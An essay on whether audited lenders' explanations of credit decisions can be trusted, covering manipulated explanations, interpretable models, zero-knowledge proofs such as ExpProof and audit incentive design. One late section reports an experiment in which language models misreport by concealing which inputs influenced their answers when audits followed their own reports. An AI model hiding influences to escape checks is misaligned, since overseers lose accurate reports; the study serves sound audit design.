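An explanation can be redundant in what it tells the auditor and still reduce the number of queries she needs. Yadav and colleagues study this reduction, which is easy to see when a score is a linear formula in 20 inputs. One honest explanation that lists all the coefficients, together with one applicant's inputs and score, determines the whole formula. Without the explanation, an auditor who sees scores needs 21 well-chosen queries. Saving 20 queries would rarely justify trusting the audited bank. Savings would be more valuable on complicated models, but it is doubtful that local explanations of those models carry much information.

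### Motive and latitude

The bank's motive to mislead and its freedom to choose how it explains the model undermine the explanation in different ways, so the argument is easier to judge if they are considered separately. Suppose the bank could defend any of ten combinations of explanation method and settings. If the model penalises Mr Smith's district, each combination has a 70% chance of listing the district among the main reasons. If the model ignores addresses, none of them will list it. The auditor initially considers the two cases equally likely, then receives a letter that doesn't mention the district.

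If the bank picked its combination blindly, a model that uses the district would produce a letter that omits it 30% of the time. Such a letter would raise the auditor's estimate of the chance that the model ignores addresses from 50% to about 77%. But if the bank tried all ten combinations and chose the most convenient, it could omit the district unless all ten listed it. If the results were independent, the bank would succeed 97% of the time ($1 - 0.7^{10}$), and the letter would raise the auditor's estimate to only 51%. Real methods applied to the same model will tend to agree more than this, which would give the bank fewer chances to omit the district. The advice to ignore explanations goes too far when the letter does name the district, because the auditor then learns a great deal, whichever way the bank chose.

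Even people with no motive to mislead can choose a wrong explanation when several fit the evidence. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica, a news organisation with no reason to protect COMPAS, fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that the scores may depend only on age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A fitted model can reproduce most of the scores while using different inputs from the original.

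Bordt and von Luxburg, two of the authors of the 2022 paper, later worked with others on what remains of the argument when the provider is entirely honest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all models that the bank might be using, as far as the auditor knows. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be those that give Mr Smith the score he actually received, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also fit the explanation he received. The explanation is *informative* if

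$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}), \qquad R_n(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

Here the $x_i$ are $n$ random applicants, and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, set by a coin flip. $R_n$, the *Rademacher complexity*, measures how well the best model in a set can match random decisions. If it stays the same after the explanation, the remaining models can match random decisions about other applicants as well as before, so the auditor has learned nothing substantial about how the bank treats those applicants.

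By this standard, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, however deep. Explanations based on the slope of the score are uninformative when the model could be any smooth function. These results hold even if the bank computes every explanation perfectly. Explanations that are each uninformative alone remain uninformative when combined.

The definition is demanding. "With 10,000 euros more income, you would have got the loan" counts as uninformative because it fixes the decision for only one further applicant, yet Mr Smith may find it very useful if he is about to get a raise. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only account for one decision. They answer that all the practical methods also probe the model at other points, and that one cannot judge a method by its explanations in isolation. This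 gives an auditor good reason to distrust the method, but the sentence about Mr Smith's income can still be true and useful to him.

Some explanations are informative under certain conditions. A SHAP explanation of a decision tree is informative if the auditor knows that the tree is shallow. A counterfactual explanation is informative, even if the auditor knows almost nothing about the model, if the bank guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the decision. To guarantee this when it tells an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, the bank must first have compared that change with others, such as a change of address. Practical counterfactual methods search for a nearby applicant who would have received a different decision, but they don't guarantee that no closer one exists.

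So a rule that takes the choice of method away from the bank would prevent much of the selection, but the bank would still choose the model, and if the model is complex, the explanation could still contain almost no information.

### When the question is one person's refusal

The argument that the audited party's explanations are redundant is most convincing when the audit is looking for patterns. To find out whether a bank treats two groups differently, a regulator needs to examine many decisions but doesn't need the bank's letters explaining them. The argument is less convincing for a customer who wants to know about one decision.

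If an auditor resubmits a rejected applicant's file to a bank's model with a different address and the model approves it, the applicant has grounds for a complaint. The auditor has also produced a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but they consider it important that the auditor designs the tests rather than the bank. This makes only the bank's explanation redundant, and someone still has to explain the refusal.

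An auditor who asks for *the* reason a bank's model refused Mr Smith a loan faces the same ambiguity as the bank. But she can get a definite answer with one query if she asks whether he would have got the loan at another address. The difficulty is choosing what to test. With 20 inputs that each have one alternative value, she could try 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Discrimination law is a reason to start with the address. If the fault were something nobody thinks to test, such as a wrongly recorded job title, an honest explanation from the bank could save her a long search. She also needs the file exactly as the bank recorded it, since the model may have refused Mr Smith based on debts that were somebody else's.

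Mr Smith cannot query the model himself. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) says that some kinds of challenge are impossible without explanations that give insight into the model, but that attributions and counterfactuals do not always provide grounds for a challenge. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and takes a position close to that of Bordt and colleagues, arguing that post-hoc explanations cannot support real contestability because they have no formal relationship to the process that produced the decision. That seems too strong for counterfactuals. The bank's sentence about 10,000 euros is a definite claim about its model, and Mr Smith can prove it wrong if he returns with the extra income and the same model refuses him again.

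A letter explaining a decision may harm the person who receives it. Bordt and colleagues worry that an explanation can make an unjustified decision look objective, which could discourage the recipient from complaining. Telling the recipient to ignore the letter is sound advice only if someone with better access will examine the case.

### Models that need no separate explanation

If the trouble comes from explaining a complex model afterwards, a bank could use a model simple enough to understand directly. Rudin argues for doing this in all high-stakes decisions. A separate explanation cannot match a complex model perfectly, she writes, because if it did, one could discard the model and use the explanation instead. If it matches 90% of the time, nobody knows whether a given applicant's case is in the other 10%.

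Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it a myth for data like a bank's, where each input has a clear meaning. Her main example is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicted arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS with its 130 or more factors. She proposes banning black boxes for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been. She admits that interpretable models take more skill and effort to build, and that companies earn money from secrecy.

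Bordt and colleagues were more cautious. They considered simple models the only solution for a society unwilling to give the bank any discretion, but warned that requiring them might impede innovation. They expected most of their criticism not to apply to simple models, but this was a guess, since they knew of no research on interpretable models in adversarial settings.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) manipulated image-recognition networks designed to be interpretable. One manipulated network classified birds with 85% accuracy, but its explanations were based on the birds' likeness to pictures of cars. These are still deep neural networks with an interpretable layer on top, and nobody could do the same to a points rule printed on one page.

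*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), by Zhong, Chen and Rudin, is more relevant to a lender. They looked for explanations that are completely faithful but reveal as little as possible, so that a company could explain its decisions without helping a competitor copy its model. The model is a set of rules, and it rejects any applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. An explanation counts as faithful if it contains every condition of one rule that the applicant met. It may include other conditions that are true of the applicant, and it need not mention any other rule.

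The points rule can be written as two rules. The bank refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000 euros, and it also refuses everyone in the penalised districts who earns less than 45,000. Mr Smith, who earns 35,000, meets only the district rule, so a faithful explanation has to name his district, and the letter about his income would fail the test. But a neighbour who earns 25,000 meets both rules, so the bank can cite the first and never mention the district. If Mr Smith is over 50, the bank can also tell him that it refuses people in his district who are over 50 and earn less than 45,000, which is true but conceals how many people the rule affects.

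So a simple model limits the bank's latitude, but doesn't remove it unless the auditor can see the rule. Even partial disclosure may help, since *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) cites a result that an auditor who knows what class of model a platform uses may need fewer queries. If she can read the rule, she will find the 15 points at once. She still can't tell from it why the bank chose those inputs, or whether a harmless-looking one, such as years at the current address, has the same effect as the postal district.

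## The case for explanations that can be proved

A bank that won't publish its lending rule can still prove facts about it. Yadav and colleagues built *ExpProof* on this possibility. They agree with Bordt and colleagues that a bank has an incentive to manipulate its explanations, but they don't conclude that an auditor should ignore those explanations. If each one comes with a proof of how the bank produced it, neither the auditor nor Mr Smith has to take the bank's word for that.

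### Deciding with one model and explaining with another

Suppose the bank refuses Mr Smith under the points rule, which takes off 15 points for his postal district. To explain the refusal, it runs LIME on a second model, which lends to anyone who earns at least 45,000 euros, wherever they live. The second model also refuses Mr Smith, and LIME correctly identifies income as its only reason. His letter accurately describes the second model, but the bank didn't use that model to refuse him. A bank could also use a model it never applies to customers to produce all the decisions and explanations an auditor requests. Yadav and colleagues raised that case in *XAudit* and left cryptographic tools to future work.

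*ExpProof* combines two such tools. One is a *commitment*, in which the bank feeds its model's weights (the numbers set by training) and a random number into a function that returns a short string, then publishes the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights, and the bank cannot find other weights that produce it. The random number matters most for simple models, because without it a competitor could try a deduction of 14 points, then 15, then 16, until the string matched.

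The commitment fixes a model but doesn't show that the bank used it. To show that, the bank needs a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A citizen can prove that she qualifies without disclosing her income. The proof is only about the number she enters, so the benefits office also needs some assurance, such as a tax authority's signature, that the number is her real income. The bank's commitment has a similar role, since it ties every proof to one fixed model.

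To prove a calculation, the bank rewrites it as a long list of equations and shows that it knows all the intermediate values needed to satisfy them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one common technique, in which the prover must answer a series of random challenges. A prover with a false result will almost certainly fail at least one of them.

### What the bank proves about Mr Smith's letter

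The procedure in *ExpProof* has four steps.

1. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a secret random number. The type and size of the model are public. LIME's settings can be public too, or the bank can commit to them.
2. Mr Smith sends in his application with a random number of his own.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
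4. Mr Smith's computer checks the proof against the published commitments, without seeing the weights.

The proof shows that the committed weights produced both the decision about Mr Smith and the model's output for every artificial applicant that LIME generates. So the bank can't use the model that ignores addresses to explain why it refused him. As long as everyone checks against the same published string, the bank also can't keep a special model for certain applicants or replace the model after an audit.

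The random numbers stop the bank from choosing a convenient sample. LIME draws its artificial applicants at random, and an unusual draw can make an important input look minor. Suppose one draw in ten leaves the postal district off the list of main reasons. A bank that can redraw in private will need about ten attempts to get a letter that omits the district. In *ExpProof*, the draw depends on the sum of the two random numbers. The bank committed to its number before it saw Mr Smith's, and he doesn't know the bank's, so neither can steer the result. The bank gets only one draw, so nine letters in ten name the district. It could still get another draw by claiming a technical fault and asking Mr Smith for a new number, so a working system would need a rule about repeats.

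The bank must also prove that it fitted LIME's straight-line formula properly and reported the largest coefficients. Redoing the fit inside a proof would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues only have the bank show that the answer is good enough. Let $P(w)$ be the quantity that LIME minimises, the error of the formula plus the penalty on its coefficients. Every such problem has a *dual*, a companion problem whose permitted solutions $v$ each give a value $D(v)$ that is no higher than the minimum of $P$. If the bank supplies a formula $\hat{w}$ and a permitted $\hat{v}$ such that

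$$P(\hat{w}) - D(\hat{v}) \le \varepsilon$$

then $\hat{w}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible fit, however the bank found it. This prevents the bank from inventing coefficients. A large $\varepsilon$ would let it choose among several nearly optimal formulas, which might rank the inputs differently, but in *ExpProof* the value of $\varepsilon$ is public.

### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets about income and credit, with between 14 and 23 inputs. Their models were small neural networks, with two layers of 16 units, and random forests of five or six trees. LIME used 300 artificial applicants and named five inputs. They also tried BorderLIME, a variant that first searches for a nearby applicant whom the model treats differently and then explains the model there. The table gives their averages for the version of each method that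 they considered most practical, on a server with 64 processors.

| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

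Checking a proof takes little computation, so the burden falls on the bank, as it should. If the bank refuses 10,000 people a month, proving every LIME explanation of a neural network at 1.2 minutes each would occupy one server for about eight days. If the bank proved only the explanations that people contest, and 2% of people contested theirs, the proofs would take about four hours. The bank cannot know in advance who will complain, so it would still have a reason to compute every explanation properly.

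The method also has less obvious drawbacks. The proof software can't handle ordinary decimals, so the researchers rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered test accuracy by about 1%. Explanations matched the models better with 5,000 artificial applicants than with 300, but the reported proving times are for 300.

These networks have only several hundred weights each. Later work has mostly extended proofs to other tasks and much larger models, rather than speeding up proofs of LIME. The survey by Xia and colleagues reports that proving a single pass of a language model with 13 billion weights over a text of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) took about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, proving the 301 passes needed for LIME with 300 artificial inputs would take nearly three days, though shorter texts would take less time. The survey also lists a company's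 claim, made in a blog post without peer review, that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. If that holds up, the estimate of three days is far too high. Special chips that can certify which program they ran are also fast, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026), in *Cognitive oracles*, prove a different kind of explanation. Their system uses satellite images to decide whether a landowner has kept enough vegetation to earn carbon credits. A landowner who disagrees with the classifier can appeal to a human jury, which sees a map of the parts of the image that influenced the result and a proof that the map was computed correctly. The researchers found that even with a small neural network, the system is economical only if disputes are rare and the settings are well chosen.

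### Fixing the procedure without cryptography

The bank could get part of the same benefit by registering a document before it explains any decisions. The document would list the explanation method, all the settings, the *seed* (the number that starts a computer's random draws) and the rule for choosing among several valid explanations. Anybody who has the model could then rerun the procedure and should get exactly the letter that Mr Smith received.

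*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* recommends this kind of full specification, down to details such as time limits and random seeds. A search for counterfactuals that stops after ten seconds may give one answer on a fast computer and another on a slow one, so the bank should state the limit as a number of steps, or at least name the hardware. The bank also shouldn't be free to pick its own seed. A regulator could require a list of seeds declared in advance, or an average over many seeds. Developers of explanation software can help by letting users control every source of randomness.

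The selection rule also needs a way to handle ties. Suppose the bank promises to give the counterfactual that changes the fewest inputs. Mr Smith's two counterfactuals, a higher income and another address, change one input each. The bank can always send the letter about income without breaking its promise. If the rule required the bank to report all tied explanations, the letter would also have to mention the address.

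An auditor with the model wouldn't have to reproduce every letter. If the bank departed from its procedure in 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such letter about 95% of the time. She does need to know that her model is the one the bank used when it sent the letters. The bank can prove this by opening a published commitment to the model for her, without a zero-knowledge proof. Mr Smith gains less from this than from *ExpProof*, because he can't check his own letter and has to rely on someone with better access.

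Reproducing a letter shows that the registered procedure could have produced it, but not that the bank chose the procedure in good faith. The bank could test 50 seeds, or 20 combinations of method and settings, on its thousands of old applications and register the one that mentions postal districts least often. It is easy to stop the bank from choosing the seed, for example by using the numbers from a public lottery drawn after registration. A sensible explanation method can't be picked at random, so the paper recommends that regulators settle on standards for each field. For banking, these might cover the acceptable kinds of model, the methods for generating counterfactuals and the criteria for ranking them.

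### What a valid proof leaves open

A cryptographic proof certifies only the calculation that somebody chose to encode, so it does not remove this difficulty. Suppose the bank argues that applicants want financial advice, so its procedure should vary only their financial details. LIME would then never test another address. Every letter would omit the postal district and still come with a valid proof, so the bank would not need to cheat on individual letters.

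The settings can have the same effect. If LIME's artificial applicants all live in Mr Smith's district and earn within 5,000 euros of his income, the model refuses every one of them, and LIME finds no reason for the refusal. BorderLIME is designed to avoid such empty explanations. *ExpProof* also lets the bank keep its settings secret behind a commitment. The proof would then show that the bank used the same settings for everyone, but outsiders could not judge whether those settings were sensible, so an auditor should insist on public ones.

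Even good settings don't make an explanation informative, because the negative results of Günther and colleagues apply to perfectly computed explanations too.

The bank can also commit to a bad model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect a model trained to give biased decisions and harmless explanations, and they suggest adding a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees and works well on data like a bank's. The proof shows that the bank trained the model correctly on a dataset it had committed to. This would expose a bank that secretly added a term to the training objective to keep its explanations harmless. But the bank still picks the data, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a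 provider who knows the audit data in advance can choose training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit and behaves quite differently on new people.

A proof about Mr Smith's application covers only that application. Luck and colleagues describe a scheme that deals with this by having the bank prove every decision against the commitment that the auditor approved. Anything outside the scheme remains unproved. For example, the bank could use a model it never committed to and send loan offers only to certain districts, or its staff could discourage people from applying. The proof also relies on Mr Smith's file as it stands, so it would not reveal that a debt listed there belongs to somebody else.

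*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection. It compares zero-knowledge proofs to the pronouncements of an oracle, because they can convince a listener that a statement is true without helping her understand why. "Good explanations are compressions, not cryptography," it concludes. The objection applies to a certificate that proves only that a model is fair. It is less of a problem for *ExpProof*, which gives Mr Smith the explanation as well as the proof, so the proof only has to show where the explanation came from. Whether the explanation helps him understand his refusal depends on LIME.

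### Who chooses the procedure

A fixed public standard prevents the bank from choosing a procedure that suits its model, but the bank can still design its model around the standard. If the standard requires letters to name five inputs, the bank could replace the 15-point deduction with smaller deductions for several inputs that correlate with living in the district, such as the type of housing and the distance to the nearest branch. If each deduction is small enough, none of these inputs will appear in the letters.

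Even when the auditor chooses the test, the provider can build its model around her procedure if she announces it early, so the order of events matters too. Luck and colleagues propose that the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws her test cases at random, so that it can't build the model around them. The provider then proves how the committed model performs on those cases.

They work out what this guarantees for accuracy. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%. She draws 10,000 cases and passes any model that errs on no more than 7% of them. A model whose true error rate is above 9% then has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing, and a model that meets the 5% limit has at most the same chance of failing. She learns nothing else about the model.

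The same order should work for explanations. Once the bank had committed to its model, the auditor would choose the method, the settings and the applicants, and the bank would have to prove the results. Her choice would be limited, because someone has to write each method in a form the proof software can handle, which took about 3,700 lines of code for *ExpProof*. She might have to pick at random from a short public list. A bank that wanted to be sure of passing would then need a model that looked harmless under every method on the list. That is harder than doing so for one method, though perhaps not much harder if the methods are similar.

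But an auditor with this much power has better uses for it. She could test the decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, and have the bank prove that every answer comes from the committed model. She could also skip the explanations and ask for a proof of fairness. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) designed such a proof. It measures fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the applicants, without running the model on a particular dataset, and is much faster than proving the model's decisions one by one.

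Such a proof also weakens trade secrecy as an excuse for silence, because a fair bank can demonstrate its score on the chosen measure without revealing its model. If these proofs became easy to produce, an auditor would have good reason to suspect a bank that declined to give one. The measure would still have to be chosen carefully, since a model can do well on one definition of fairness and badly on another.

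The commitment is therefore more useful to the auditor than the proved explanation. Mr Smith, however, has no query access and wants to know about one refusal. The bank could let him name one change to his application, then prove what the committed model would have decided. If he asks about an address in another district, the bank has to prove two decisions, the original and the altered one, whereas LIME would require 301. He would get a definite answer that doesn't depend on the bank's choice of explanation method, but he would have to guess which input to ask about.

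## The case for making honest explanation pay

A cryptographic proof restricts how the bank can cheat but doesn't change its motive. The bank would still prefer a letter that doesn't mention Mr Smith's postal district. Some economists and computer scientists treat that motive as something a regulator can change. She cannot make the bank share her aims, but she decides what it must describe, which of its statements she checks and how much it loses by admitting a fault.

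### What to ask about a complicated model

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study a regulator who oversees a lender's scoring model but can't understand all of it. The lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator values accuracy too, but also wants something the lender doesn't, such as a smaller gap between the scores of two ethnic groups. She sees only a short description of the model, which is the linear formula in a few chosen inputs that comes closest to its scores. She can dictate the weights in that formula, and the lender must then build a model whose description matches them.

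If $x_S$ stands for the inputs in the description and $\beta^P$ for the regulator's weights, the lender builds

$$\hat{f}(x) = x_S^{\top}\beta^P + r^A(x)$$

where $r^A$ is the part of its own favourite model that the description doesn't capture. The regulator controls the part she can see and the lender keeps the rest.

She could close this gap by requiring the lender to use the short formula as its whole model. She would then control everything, but the model would predict less well. Let $f$ be the model that the lender would choose if left alone, and $f^P$ the one that the regulator would choose. If both policies use the same inputs, she does better by allowing complex models whenever

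$$\min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x) - f^P(x) - x_S^{\top}\beta\right)^2\right] < \min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f^P(x) - x_S^{\top}\beta\right)^2\right]$$

The left side is the part of their disagreement that the description misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a short formula can't reproduce. Suppose a short formula would miss 40 units of her ideal model, while the disagreement comes to 20 units, of which the description catches 15. She loses 40 units if she insists on the short formula. If she allows the complex model, she loses 5 with the description and only 20 without it.

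A ban on complex models makes sense for the regulator only if she and the bank disagree a great deal in ways that the description can't capture, or if simple models are nearly as good. Rudin believes that simple models usually are nearly as good for data like a bank's, so she disagrees with Blattner and colleagues mainly about a fact that one could check for each kind of loan.

A ban on flexible models can create a conflict where none existed. Suppose the bank and the regulator want the same prediction for every individual, but the bank cares about customers nationwide and the regulator about those in one poor region. A flexible model can give each applicant the most accurate score, which suits both. A short formula has to give up accuracy for some applicants to gain it for others, and the bank and the regulator will disagree about which applicants should get the less accurate scores.

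The regulator must also decide which inputs the description should contain. Many explanation tools select the inputs that best summarise the model's average behaviour. Suppose half of all applicants have defaulted before, one in ten lives in a penalised district, the two are unrelated, and each lowers the score by 15 points. Past default then accounts for nearly three times as much of the variation in scores as the district does, so if the description has room for only one input, these tools will select past default. The regulator would learn nothing about the district, only about defaults, which she and the bank do not dispute.

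Blattner and colleagues prove that the best description for her uses the inputs that best predict the disagreement, $f - f^P$. If she worries about a gap between two groups, she should ask about the inputs that best predict an applicant's group, even if they contribute little to the score.

### A test on credit card data

The researchers tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The models used up to 518 variables to predict who would repay over the following two years. None of the models used ethnicity, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses to measure the gaps. Each description contained five variables, and the simulated lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The gaps in the table are percentage points in favour of non-minority applicants.

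| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average predicted repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unconstrained | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, constrained by a general description | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, constrained by a targeted description | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

Both constrained models were fairer and more accurate than the simple one. The general description mostly used variables about missed payments and debt collection. One of its constraints cut the weight from 0.26 to 0.14 on the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted description brought in variables about access to credit, such as a person's average card limit, which were more informative about group membership.

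The approval gap vanished at a cutoff of 85%, but average scores still differed by 4 points, so a gap could reappear at another cutoff or in the interest rates that people pay. Making the model fairer also made it less accurate, leaving its error the same as that of a basic model that used only a commercial credit score. The comparison also somewhat understates how well simple models can perform. A linear formula with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the unconstrained complex model, so most of the simple model's disadvantage came from its limit of five variables. A formula with 518 weights is too long to understand at a glance, but a carefully designed points rule with 15 or 20 inputs might have done well.

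In a second test, the regulator worried about losses in a recession rather than fairness. Descriptions again beat the simple model, but the kind of description made little difference. A history of missed payments matters both to the ordinary score and to the risk of default in a recession, so the general description already covered most of the disagreement.

Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator gets a true description, computed from the model. They show her what to ask for, but a bank that supplied the figures itself could still falsify them unless it had to prove they were correct. They also assume that the lender cares only about accuracy. A lender that wanted to avoid certain districts could do so in the part of the model that the description does not constrain. The regulator also has to know what the conflict is about before she can target it, so their approach helps with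 postal districts but not with a fault that nobody has thought of.

### How checking can reward silence

An auditor who relies on the bank's own account of its model has to check some of it. If she can't check everything and concentrates on the inputs that the bank calls important, she rewards the bank for saying as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues show this in a paper mainly about language models that report on their own answers.

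They define the influence $\Delta_j$ of an input as the probability that the decision changes when somebody replaces that input with a random alternative. For Mr Smith's address, the auditor would draw other addresses at random and resubmit his application. The bank reports an influence $p_j$ between 0 and 1 for each input. If she checks an input, she runs $n$ tests, notes the share $\hat{D}_j$ in which the decision changed, and penalises the bank by the square of the difference. On average the penalty is

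$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_j - \hat{D}_j)^2\right] = (p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The bank can reduce the first term to zero by being honest. The second comes from chance in the tests, so even an honest bank incurs it. If the true influence of an address is 0.5 and the auditor runs three tests, the share of tests in which the decision changes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A truthful report of 0.5 therefore never matches the result exactly, and the bank's average penalty is 0.083.

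If the auditor picks the inputs to check without looking at the report, the second term is the same whatever the bank reports, and the bank minimises the total by being honest. If she instead divides her checks in proportion to the influence that the bank reports, she never checks an input with a reported influence of zero. A bank that reports zero for everything then incurs no penalty, while an honest bank is penalised for the chance errors in her tests, even if it has nothing to hide.

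Paying for completeness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she adds a bonus $R$ for each input that the bank reported and she checked. If the bank reports $p_j$ for an input with no influence, it loses $p_j^2$ and earns $R$, so it profits from any exaggeration smaller than $\sqrt{R}$. It will pad its reports with inputs that played no part in the decision. Mr Smith would get a long list of reasons, most of them irrelevant, and might not notice the one that matters.

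### Checks that ignore the report

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to spread a share $\alpha$ of the checks evenly over all the inputs, whatever the report claims, and to let the rest follow the report. If $\alpha$ is 1, honesty is strictly the best policy for the bank. For smaller shares, they work out when an honest report costs it less than a report of all zeros. With $m$ inputs, the share has to exceed

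$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1+B}, \qquad B = \frac{\left(\sum_j \Delta_j\right)\left(\sum_j \Delta_j^2\right)}{m \sum_j \Delta_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

$B$ is large when silence would create big errors and the tests are precise, and then a small share of independent checks is enough.

Suppose the bank's report covers four inputs. Income and address each have an influence of 0.5, and age and job title have none. With three tests per input, $c_j$ is 0.083 for income and address and zero for the other two. Then $B = 0.5/(4 \times 0.083) = 1.5$, so the threshold is $1/2.5$, or 40%. The table gives the bank's average penalty per check.

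| Share of checks that ignore the report | Honest report | All zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| 40% | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 70% | 0.054 | 0.117 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that 10% is enough in practice, but in this example, at a 10% share, honesty would cost the bank almost five times as much as silence. With ten tests per input instead of three, $B$ rises to 5 and the threshold falls to about 17%, which is still above 10%. The threshold does not depend on how many inputs the auditor checks, so if she can run only a fixed number of tests, she lowers it by running more tests on each of fewer inputs.

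The formula compares honesty only with complete silence. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues found no other distortion that was better for the audited party than honesty once the share reached 10%, but such distortions can exist. In the four-input example, if half the checks ignore the report, an honest bank pays 0.0625 per check. If it also claims an influence of 0.1 each for age and job title, it pays 0.0589, because some checks then fall on those two irrelevant inputs instead of on income and address, where chance errors increase the payment. This slight exaggeration does much less harm than leaving out the address, but the incentive to distort disappears completely only if every check ignores the report.

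An auditor who ignores the report can still use everything else she knows. Zhang and colleagues point out that she can give more weight to inputs that are known to be dangerous or that others have under-reported in the past. An auditor of banks could decide to test addresses more often than job titles, provided she decides this before reading the letter.

### A simulated agent and five language models

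Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with 200 questions from each of four standard collections, covering arithmetic, social stereotypes, reading and general knowledge. Five language models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families answered each question and rated how much each part of the question had influenced the answer. The researchers then altered each part three times to see whether the answer changed.

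They first gave the measured influences to a simulated agent that always sends the report with the lowest expected penalty. When checks followed its reports, it falsely reported zero for 36.9% of the factors and was truthful about the other 63.1%. With a bonus for completeness, it inflated 63.1% of the factors, all of them irrelevant. The matching figures suggest that the agent had been truthful only about the irrelevant factors, for which zero was correct, and had hidden every factor that mattered.

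When every check was chosen without regard to the agent's reports, the agent was always truthful. When only 10% of checks were chosen this way, it was truthful about 98% of the time. Two other standard scoring formulas gave much the same results as the squared penalty, so the problem is how checks are chosen, not how reports are scored. The 10% share may have worked partly because of how the researchers measured influence. Three tests can easily give a measured influence of exactly 0 or 1, and the simulation treats such a factor as free of chance error, which pushes the share of these checks needed for truthfulness towards zero. Many of a bank's inputs have partial influence and would need a larger share.

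Zhang and colleagues then asked the language models themselves to choose from a menu of reports, including the truthful one and one with all zeros. In one version, they printed the expected reward beside each option. The models overwhelmingly chose zeros when checks followed the report and the truth when they didn't. This is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, because the instructions told the models to pick the option with the highest reward, so they only had to find the largest number. When the models had only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the consequences, they chose the truthful report much less often and adapted far less to the rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they hid more when checks followed the report, most clearly the two strongest models. Zhang and colleagues claim only that these last results point in the predicted direction.

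So these models didn't reliably discover the advantage of silence for themselves. A bank's legal department presumably would.

Some of the models' reports were wrong even without rewards. On the questions about stereotypes, the models often understated how much a person's identity had influenced their answers. On one reading question, a model named only one of ten paragraphs as important, although its answer changed whichever paragraph the researchers altered. Zhang and colleagues consider this a mistake rather than concealment. Checks that ignore the report are useful against both mistakes and concealment, because an auditor who follows the report will miss whatever the provider has overlooked.

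### When the bank gains by hiding something

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the audited party hides things only to avoid penalties for chance errors. Mr Smith's bank has a stronger motive, because it would have to pay compensation if it admitted to the postal rule. The calculations below add such a motive and do not come from the paper.

Let $b$ be what the bank gains by hiding an input. Suppose the auditor checks that input with probability $\sigma$, regardless of the report, and charges $w$ euros per unit of squared error. An honest bank already pays for chance errors, so if it reports zero instead of the true influence $\Delta$, its expected penalty rises by $w\sigma\Delta^2$. Hiding the input pays when

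$$b > w\,\sigma\,\Delta^2$$

This is the earlier break-even condition with a fine that grows with the size of the omission. Suppose hiding the address saves the bank 2 million euros and the auditor checks it half the time. If the address's influence is 0.5, $w$ has to be at least 16 million. If the influence is only 0.1, $w$ has to be at least 400 million.

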